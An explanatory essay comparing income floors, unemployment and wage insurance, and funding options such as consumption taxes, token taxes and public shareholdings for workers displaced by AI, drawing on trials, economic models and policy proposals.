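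Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Bernhard and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, which found that the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Because the whole state receives the money, this result includes any jobs that the extra spending creates, which trials with scattered recipients would miss. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, according to Vivalt and colleagues, little more than a tenth of what recipients in their own trial received in a year.

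### Why a trial with outside money can mislead

None of these schemes raised a tax on workers to pay for the floor. About 140,000 private donors funded the German trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The Finnish trial kept the existing tax schedule. The government had wanted to include people with jobs, but the tax authority could not change the rules in time.

Trial recipients got *G* without paying *t*. In a trial, a worker who earns the average of $45,000 would be $12,000 a year richer and might work less because she could afford to. Under a tax-funded floor, she would pay $12,000 in tax, which would cancel out the grant, and she would keep only 73 cents of each extra dollar she earned. That might also lead her to work less, but a trial funded with outside money cannot measure this effect.

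Someone in an income floor trial who knows that the payments will stop after three years has good reason to keep a job that a permanent floor might let her leave. A trial with a few hundred or a few thousand recipients is too small to change wages, prices or rents. Three years is also too short to show whether people with a permanent floor would save less, or whether their children would be less likely to go to college.

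### Models of a tax-funded floor

Daruich and Fernández (2022), in *Universal Basic Income*, built a model of the American economy to study the long-run effects of a basic income. The people in it face unpredictable wages and periods without work, and can borrow only a limited amount. They decide how much to work and save, whether to go to college, and how much to spend on their children's skills. The basic income gives each adult the equivalent of $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars. It costs 18 per cent of GDP at first, and a higher tax on labour income pays for it.

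Daruich and Fernández also used their model to simulate something like a trial. If a single generation receives the basic income and nobody pays for it, its members gain as much as they would from 27 per cent more consumption. They work about 10 per cent fewer hours and spend more on their children's skills. If the same generation has to fund the basic income through its own taxes, it loses the equivalent of 4 per cent of consumption, works 17 per cent fewer hours and spends less on its children. The second case somewhat overstates the burden, because in a real scheme older, better-paid workers would pay part of the tax for younger ones. Even so, a policy that brings large gains in a trial with outside funding can be harmful when taxes have to pay for it.

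When everyone receives the basic income permanently, the average marginal tax rate on labour immediately rises by 28.6 percentage points, and GDP eventually falls by 19.9 per cent. People who are already adults when the policy starts lose the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption on average, and people born into the new economy lose 22 per cent. After-tax income inequality falls by about half. The least skilled quarter of adults gain, but only 26.5 per cent of all adults would favour the policy.

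The long-run loss is so large because the tax reduces the reward for saving and investing in children. Each generation inherits less capital and skill, so the tax rate has to rise further. If children's skills did not respond, the long-run loss would be half as large. If the capital stock and the interest rate did not change, current adults would gain from basic income and later generations would lose about 4 per cent.

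The choice of tax can reverse the result. With a consumption tax instead of the higher labour tax, every generation gains on average. Daruich and Fernández attribute this gain to the change of tax and find that adding a basic income makes it smaller. Conesa and colleagues and, separately, Luduvice find long-run gains from a basic income of similar size. Their models use consumption taxes and leave out parents' investment in children.

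Daruich and Fernández also tested a riskier economy, in which automation puts more people out of work. In that economy, the floor is less harmful to current adults, who have little chance to change earlier decisions about education and saving, but more harmful to later generations. They note that they did not design the model to study automation. In the model, most income still comes from work, so it offers little evidence about a floor funded from the profits of AI.

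Fabre and colleagues compared basic income with unemployment insurance. In their model, people lose their jobs at random and can save but not borrow. Insurance does better than basic income, even though it costs $500 a year per unemployed person to run and one in five people who refuse a job still collect benefits. In the labour market of 2011, the best insurance replaces 25 per cent of pay, while the best basic income is 2.25 per cent of pay, or about $2,000 a year. A larger basic income leads people to quit, which raises the tax on those who still work. The best combination of the two contains no basic income.

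The best unemployment insurance is only slightly better than the best basic income, partly because people also protect themselves by saving. A 0.18 per cent rise in consumption under basic income would make people equally content with either. Basic income is better if more than about half of those who refuse work can collect unemployment benefits. That might well happen with insurance for freelancers, because their losses are so hard to verify.

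The model also gives every worker the same wage and leaves out lasting falls in pay, which are the main risk from automation. According to BIEN, a network of basic income supporters and researchers, the economist Ed Dolan replied that the findings do not justify rejecting basic income outright and that its financing and design matter.

### Three objections

The most common complaint is that a universal payment goes mostly to people who have lost nothing. Supporters answer that taxes recover most of it. In the example, the worker pays $16,000 in tax in a good year and gets $12,000 back, so only $4,000 moves from good years to bad. Supporters are right about the cost, but the worker still faces a tax rate of 26.7 per cent, so the effect on work remains.

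Some critics object on moral grounds to paying people who could work but choose not to. The philosopher John Rawls argued that society should not subsidise lives devoted to leisure, and gave the example of surfers in Malibu. Philippe Van Parijs, another philosopher, defends paying the surfers, arguing that freedom is worth little to people who lack the means to use it.

A floor also replaces little of a high wage. With a $12,000 floor, someone who earns $120,000 has $100,000 after tax, and her income would drop to $12,000 if she lost her job. The income of someone who earns $20,000 would drop from about $26,700 to $12,000. To replace half of the high earner's after-tax income, the floor would have to rise to about $32,700 and the tax rate to 73 per cent.

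Supporters can reply that a floor is meant to prevent poverty, and that earnings-related insurance can supplement it. Fabre and colleagues found that the best mix of the two contains no basic income, which counts against this reply, but in their model everyone who loses a job qualifies for unemployment insurance. In the United States, many people who lose a job do not qualify, and a floor is most useful to them.

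The hardest objection to answer is the size of the tax. The rate has to equal the floor divided by average earnings, and the average includes people who earn nothing. If one adult in five has no earnings, the average in the example falls from $45,000 to $36,000 and the rate rises to 33.3 per cent, on top of existing taxes. If AI pushes wages down, a tax on wages will also raise less while more people need the floor.

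Replacing existing redistribution programmes with a basic income would save money, but Daruich and Fernández still find losses. The savings on administration are far too small to offset them, since they would have to equal a quarter of the cost of all public employees before current adults gained.

The German trial gives a more favourable estimate. Lower earnings cost the state about €90 per recipient each month, or 7.5 per cent of the payment, though this figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bernhard and colleagues infer that basic income is worthwhile if society values money in recipients' hands at least 7.5 per cent more than the cost of raising that money. But that cost must include the effect of higher taxes on work, which the trial did not measure.

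### Payments triggered by the labour market

A triggered payment, made only when unemployment is high, doesn't require high taxes in ordinary years. Suppose a government pays every adult $12,000 in any year when unemployment passes a threshold, and this happens once in twenty years. The policy costs an average of $600 per adult per year, though the government must pay the full $12,000 in a single year. As with Shiller's livelihood insurance, no one can trigger the payment by working less. But someone who loses a job in a year when unemployment stays below the threshold gets nothing.

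In April 2026 Alex Bores, then a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed an "AI dividend". According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, direct payments would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". The money would come from a tax on tokens (the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure usage), public stakes in leading AI companies, and ending tax incentives to invest in AI that reduces work. Some of it would fund worker training and AI oversight.

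Bores compares the dividend to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. But insurers collect premiums before the fire, while a token tax raises little until people use AI heavily. The public stakes fit the comparison better. If the government acquired them early, they would gain value in much the same circumstances in which workers lose their jobs, and they would cover people who cannot afford shares. Political groups funded by AI billionaires have spent heavily to defeat Bores.

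Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, published a framework in June that ties policy to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, the government would offer wage insurance and give people investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically. It would also make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out and to new entrants to the workforce who could not find a job after a documented search.

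If unemployment passed its historical peaks, benefits would gradually shift from being based on previous pay to a common floor. Anthropic argues that paying people in proportion to an old wage becomes harder to defend when they have been out of work for years. It names universal basic income and a public fund that invests in AI as possible next steps, but does not yet advocate either.

AI companies have an interest in these proposals. People may accept the technology more readily if they expect to share in the gains, and voters who own AI shares through a public account would have a reason to want the companies to prosper. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its "fair share", but its framework mentions taxes on AI use only for the most severe scenario. OpenAI, which funded most of the payments in the American trial, has a similar interest in it.

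The unemployment rate may also be the wrong trigger, because weaker hiring of young people hardly affects it. Under Anthropic's framework, new entrants would receive no monthly payments until the rate more than doubled from its current 4.0 per cent. Anthropic does advise governments to watch other signals, including wages and the share of people in the labour force. A trigger based on young people's employment would react sooner, but it would also have started payments in the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

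## The schemes compared on the same workers, and what each costs at scale

The same fall in income can bring one person several payments and another none, depending on what caused it. Four cases show the differences. An accountant aged 55 loses a job that paid $80,000 a year, spends six months out of work and then takes another at $50,000. In the second case, the same accountant finds no work for three years. A freelance designer's income drops from $45,000 a year to $27,000 and stays there, although nobody has laid him off. A graduate hopes for a job at $55,000, but no firm hires her.

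In this comparison, unemployment insurance pays half of previous wages for 26 weeks, which Dynan and colleagues describe as the usual American terms before caps. Wage insurance pays half the gap between old and new pay for two years. A portable account holds five years of contributions at 4 per cent of earnings, without interest. The income floor pays everyone $12,000 a year, funded by a 26.7 per cent tax on all earnings. The table gives three-year totals and leaves out what workers pay towards the first two schemes.

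| Worker | Earnings lost | Unemployment benefit | Wage insurance | Account | Floor minus its tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant, new job after six months | $115,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $16,000 | $2,700 |
| Accountant, no job for three years | $240,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $16,000 | $36,000 |
| Designer with less work | $54,000 | $0 | $0 | $9,000 | $14,400 |
| Graduate without a first job | $165,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $36,000 |

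Unemployment benefits and wage insurance together replace 43 per cent of the accountant's loss if she finds a job after six months. If she finds none, her loss more than doubles and the two schemes replace only 8 per cent of it.

The table understates how much the floor helps the accountant who finds a new job, making it look almost worthless to her. While she earned $80,000, she paid $21,300 in tax and got $12,000 back, so the floor cost her $9,300 a year. After the loss she no longer pays that. Compared with keeping her old job, the floor and its tax replace $30,700 of the $115,000 loss. They replace 26.7 per cent of any loss, whatever its cause or duration.

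### Changing one rule

Capping unemployment benefits at $500 a week would cut the accountant's total from $20,000 to $13,000. An employee who earned $45,000 would lose nothing, because half of that wage is $433 a week, which is below the cap. Caps save money and favour lower-paid workers, but they weaken the insurance for well-paid office workers, whose jobs AI may threaten most.

An age limit of 50 on wage insurance would not affect the accountant. A colleague aged 45 with the same losses would receive $20,000 instead of $50,000, although she has twenty years of lower pay ahead of her, compared with the accountant's ten. The limits in the old American scheme would hurt the accountant too. She would get at most $10,000, and nothing if her new job paid $51,000 instead of $50,000.

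Doubling the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks would give another $20,000 to the accountant who finds no job, but nothing to the one who starts work after six months, unless she responded by waiting longer to take a job. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that people search harder, and accept lower pay, as their benefits run out. They also cite research finding that benefits should be higher when jobs are scarce.

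The designer could receive $18,000 over two years, a third of his loss, if wage insurance accepted tax returns as proof of a fall in income. No change to the replacement rate, the cap or the time limit would help the graduate.

### Triggers, incentives and paperwork

| Scheme | What starts the payment | Losses it suits | Effect on work | What officials must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | A layoff | Short spells without work | Can lengthen the search for a job | Past pay, the reason the job ended, job search |
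| Wage insurance | A new job at lower pay | The first years of a lasting pay cut | Rewards a quick return, but weakens the reason to hold out for better pay | Old and new pay |
| Portable account | The worker's decision | Small, temporary losses | Little, since the money is the worker's own | Contributions |
| Income floor | Nothing, because it pays all the time | Part of any loss | The tax reduces the reward for working | Identity, and earnings for the tax |

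The Argument gives an example of what could go wrong with a special programme for jobs lost to AI. If the government had created subsidies for radiologists ten years ago, after a prominent forecast that AI would replace them, it would have helped people who are still in demand. Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise for wage insurance. Officials could look for signs of lasting change, such as a mass layoff, a shrinking occupation or an unusually large pay cut in the next job, instead of asking whether AI caused the layoff.

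Wage insurance can also seem unfair to the accountant's new colleague, who has always earned $50,000 and so receives nothing. Dynan and colleagues think that funding the scheme from taxes on employed workers might answer this objection. The colleague would then have the same insurance against a fall in his own pay.

### Which schemes combine

Unemployment insurance and wage insurance work better together than separately. While the accountant draws benefits at a rate of $40,000 a year, taking a job at $50,000 raises her income by only $10,000 a year. Wage insurance would bring her income from that job to $65,000, raising the gain to $25,000. An account can be combined with either scheme and can cover the weeks before the first payment arrives.

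Combining a floor with unemployment insurance can leave a worker worse off for taking a job. If the floor's tax applied to wages but not to benefits, the accountant would keep about $36,700 of her new salary but give up $40,000 in benefits. If benefits were taxed at the same rate, she would gain about $7,300 a year by working, and wage insurance would raise that gain to $18,300.

*Resilient by Design* proposes temporary insurance for displaced workers and a small "digital dividend" for everyone. A tax on the digital sector would fund the dividend, which the government could raise if jobs became scarce across the economy. The insurance would mainly help the accountant, while the dividend would also reach the designer and the graduate. A dividend of $1,000 a year would give the graduate only $3,000 over three years, but the government would have a working payment system if it later needed to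 pay more.

Repeated extensions could turn unemployment insurance into a floor anyway. A commenter on The Argument's article pointed out that it would become a basic income if it dropped the time limit and the duty to apply for jobs, then admitted people who had never had a job or had left one to freelance.

Others doubt that cash is the right answer for people like the graduate. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, would prefer large subsidies for work, including meaningful tasks that are badly paid today. Such a subsidy would reach the graduate only if it led someone to offer her a job. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans what they would prefer if machines did almost all paid work; 39 per cent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 per cent chose a monthly payment to every adult.

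### When claims arrive together

The four cases assume that the money is there. It comes from people who still have jobs, so the number of people claiming at once matters as much as the rules. Suppose a share *d* of the workforce has lost its jobs, everyone earned the same wage *w*, and benefits replace half of it for as long as people are out of work. Benefits then cost 0.5*dw* per member of the workforce. A contribution at rate *c* on the remaining wages raises *c*(1 − *d*)*w*. The two are equal when

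*c* = 0.5*d* / (1 − *d*).

The table compares this rate with the tax needed for a $12,000 floor. Both columns assume that people with jobs earn $45,000. The gain from working is how much more someone with a job has to live on than someone without one.

| Share without work | Contribution for half-pay benefits | Gain from working | Tax for a $12,000 floor | Gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
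| 5% | 2.6% | $21,300 | 28.1% | $32,400 |
| 10% | 5.6% | $20,000 | 29.6% | $31,700 |
| 20% | 12.5% | $16,900 | 33.3% | $30,000 |
| 35% | 26.9% | $10,400 | 41.0% | $26,500 |
| 50% | 50.0% | $0 | 53.3% | $21,000 |

When few people are out of work, unemployment insurance is far cheaper than a floor. With 5 per cent out of work, the accountant on $80,000 would contribute about $2,100 a year to the insurance, while the floor would cost her about $10,500 after subtracting the payment she receives. With 50 per cent out of work, the two schemes take nearly the same share of wages. Half-pay benefits then leave workers and non-workers with $22,500 each, so nobody gains by having a job. Under the floor, people still gain by working, but those without jobs get $12,000.

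Wage insurance costs less because the people who receive it still earn and contribute. The contribution rate would be about 4.1 per cent if a fifth of the workforce drew it after pay cuts of 37.5 per cent, like the accountant's, and 11.5 per cent if half did. Accounts never need a higher rate, because each person draws only their own savings, but five years of contributions add up to only about ten weeks' pay.

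A universal floor is expensive from the start. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. On the same basis, paying $12,000 would cost over $4 trillion.

### Why a fund that depends on wages fails

Job losses raise the cost of benefits and shrink the wages that pay for them, a danger AI Frontiers calls a "displacement time bomb". The formula understates the problem in some ways. If 20 per cent of workers lose their jobs, it gives a rate of 12.5 per cent. The rate rises to 13.9 per cent if competition for the remaining jobs pushes wages down by a tenth, or to 18.8 per cent if those who lost their jobs had earned 50 per cent more than those who kept theirs and no cap limits their benefits.

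The contribution can also cause further job losses, because firms pay it on workers but not on software. At 12.5 per cent, it adds $5,500 to the cost of a worker earning $44,000 if the employer bears it. Software that does the same work for $47,000 would have cost more than the worker without the contribution, but is cheaper with it. Each job lost this way raises the contribution on the remaining jobs.

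Borrowing solves the problem if the shock is temporary. Suppose 20 per cent of workers are out of work in one year out of twenty and 5 per cent in the other nineteen. A government that borrows in the bad year and repays in the others can charge a steady 3.1 per cent, ignoring interest, instead of 2.6 per cent in normal years and 12.5 per cent in the bad one. Anthropic calls this textbook policy for a rapid rise in unemployment, but argues that lasting displacement needs a lasting source of revenue. If the 20 per cent never return to work, the government has no good years in which to repay the debt.

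### How much revenue depends on work

General taxes face a similar difficulty. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the research organisation RAND, reports that taxes on labour provide about two thirds of American federal revenue, and that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of working hours over 15 years. If those hours vanished and had earned average pay, federal revenue would fall by about 7 to 10 per cent. It could fall further, because Wenger expects highly paid people such as lawyers and software developers to lose the most work. It would fall less if displaced workers found other jobs. It would also fall less if AI firms charged monopoly prices, because the government could tax their profits, whereas competition would pass the savings on to customers.

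Dynan and colleagues examine how AI could affect federal debt. In their most disruptive scenario, AI raises GDP by about 35 per cent over 30 years but removes 6 per cent of workers from employment, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Those households now pay an average of 25.9 per cent of their income in federal tax, but Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of only 15 per cent on the extra capital income. They reach this rate by averaging about 10 per cent on new investments that earn an ordinary return and 28 per cent on existing assets and exceptional profits, then allowing for some evasion. At 15 per cent, an extra $1 trillion of income brings in $150 billion in federal tax, compared with $259 billion at 25.9 per cent.

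Growth still outweighs the lower tax rate in this scenario. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056, and Dynan and colleagues find that it would end 49 percentage points lower. If labour had shared in the extra income of the richest fifth, debt would have been 94 points lower. But the estimate includes no new help for displaced workers, and much of the improvement comes from letting existing public spending shrink relative to the economy. Dynan and colleagues warn that this gain may be partly illusory, since past governments have usually let many kinds of spending grow with GDP.

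A loss of 6 per cent of jobs is small compared with the higher rows of the table. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider an economy in which machines do almost all the work. Let *s* be labour's share of national income and *ε* the percentage by which people cut their work when the share of pay they keep falls by 1 per cent. The most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

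*s* / (1 + *εs*),

at a tax rate of 1 / (1 + *εs*). If *ε* is 0.5 and labour receives two thirds of income, roughly as it does today, the limit is 50 per cent of output, at a tax rate of 75 per cent. If labour's share falls to a tenth, the limit is 9.5 per cent of output, even at a tax rate of 95 per cent. American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25 per cent, which a labour tax could no longer match once labour's share fell below about 29 per cent.

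These are shares of output, and output might be much larger. If the economy had grown sixfold, 9.5 per cent of its output would be worth more than 50 per cent of today's. A floor fixed at $12,000 could then be easier to afford, but one that rose in line with average income would not be.

### Taxing consumption, capital or AI

Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement is a tax on consumption. If it had to raise all of today's American tax revenue, the rate would be about 37.5 per cent, adding $37.50 to a $100 purchase. Owners of capital would pay when they spent their profits, and saving would remain as attractive as before. They show that a constant tax at this rate is equivalent to taxing wages and existing wealth at about 27 per cent.

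People on benefits would pay the consumption tax too. If prices before tax stayed the same, a $12,000 floor would have to rise to $16,500 to buy as much as before. High rates would encourage people to evade the tax and to do more at home, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Weinzierl is less worried about these distortions because most rich countries already tax consumption and a very productive economy might need only low rates.

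A consumption tax also collects little from owners who reinvest almost everything. Korinek and Lockwood argue that if AI systems eventually absorb most of the economy's output in this way, governments will have to tax their capital directly. In a simple model, the best rate is about 4 per cent of the capital each year, and it depends on how much people prefer income now to income later.

Before that point, they consider a tax on the ordinary return to capital a poor substitute, because it discourages investment. Their proof assumes that people can borrow freely and that their earning power never changes. Displaced workers often cannot borrow, and their earning power has just fallen, so the result applies less well to them. Weinzierl adds that nearly all countries tax capital anyway, and that doing so may help people accept the economic system as legitimate. Dynan and colleagues raise the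 more practical problem that capital can move abroad unless governments coordinate their taxes.

Taxing only exceptional profits would not discourage investment, because these are by definition profits beyond what the investor needed to go ahead. But a tax office cannot easily tell them from the reward for a risky project that happened to succeed.

Korinek and Lockwood treat taxes on computing hardware or robots as taxes on capital, with the same drawback. They prefer a tax on the tokens that consumers use, which works like a consumption tax, and would exempt tokens that businesses use. Software that a business uses to replace a claims clerk would therefore go untaxed. Economists who want to slow automation, such as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, would tax that use. Korinek and Lockwood accept that such a tax can steer firms towards technology that helps workers, but say this stops working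 once labour has lost most of its value.

Six bills on AI and work introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 dealt mainly with measurement and training, according to GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a later proposal for a tax on AI tokens that would pay for jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment.

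### Owning part of the companies

A government can also collect income from AI by owning shares. Korinek and Lockwood regard a state-owned investment fund (a sovereign wealth fund) as a kind of insurance for the public budget. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund earns little, but the government still collects tax on wages. If AI replaces much of the workforce, wage taxes raise too little, but the fund's returns are likely to rise.

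At a return of 4 per cent, the fund would need $300,000 of assets per adult to support a floor of $12,000 a year by itself. If the government bought shares before their value quadrupled, it would need to spend $75,000 per adult.

Dynan and colleagues see some advantages in a public shareholding over a higher tax rate. A later Congress can cut a tax with a narrow majority, but would find it harder to give away the public's shares. Companies also work hard to reduce their tax bills to leave more for shareholders, who would include the public. But if the government borrows to buy the shares, it is betting that they will earn more than the interest on its debt. It might also have to invest in private companies, because much of the gain from AI may arise before the public can buy shares in them. Politicians might be tempted to influence how companies behave when the government owns their shares.

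Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking the shares instead of buying them. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares to a new fund. The fund would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, an unexpected tax on existing capital does not discourage investment, because the investment has already happened. They still consider it impractical, since owners would call it expropriation and investors would have reason to expect another such tax. Dynan and colleagues add that a law aimed only at AI companies would have to define what an AI company is.

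Dynan and colleagues also suggest that the law could start public share purchases automatically once capital's share of national income passed a set level. Investors might see the change coming before the official statistics recorded it and bid up share prices, so the government would buy after much of the rise. As an alternative, Dynan and colleagues propose buying a modest amount now. This would reduce that risk, but the public would bear the loss if AI shares fell.
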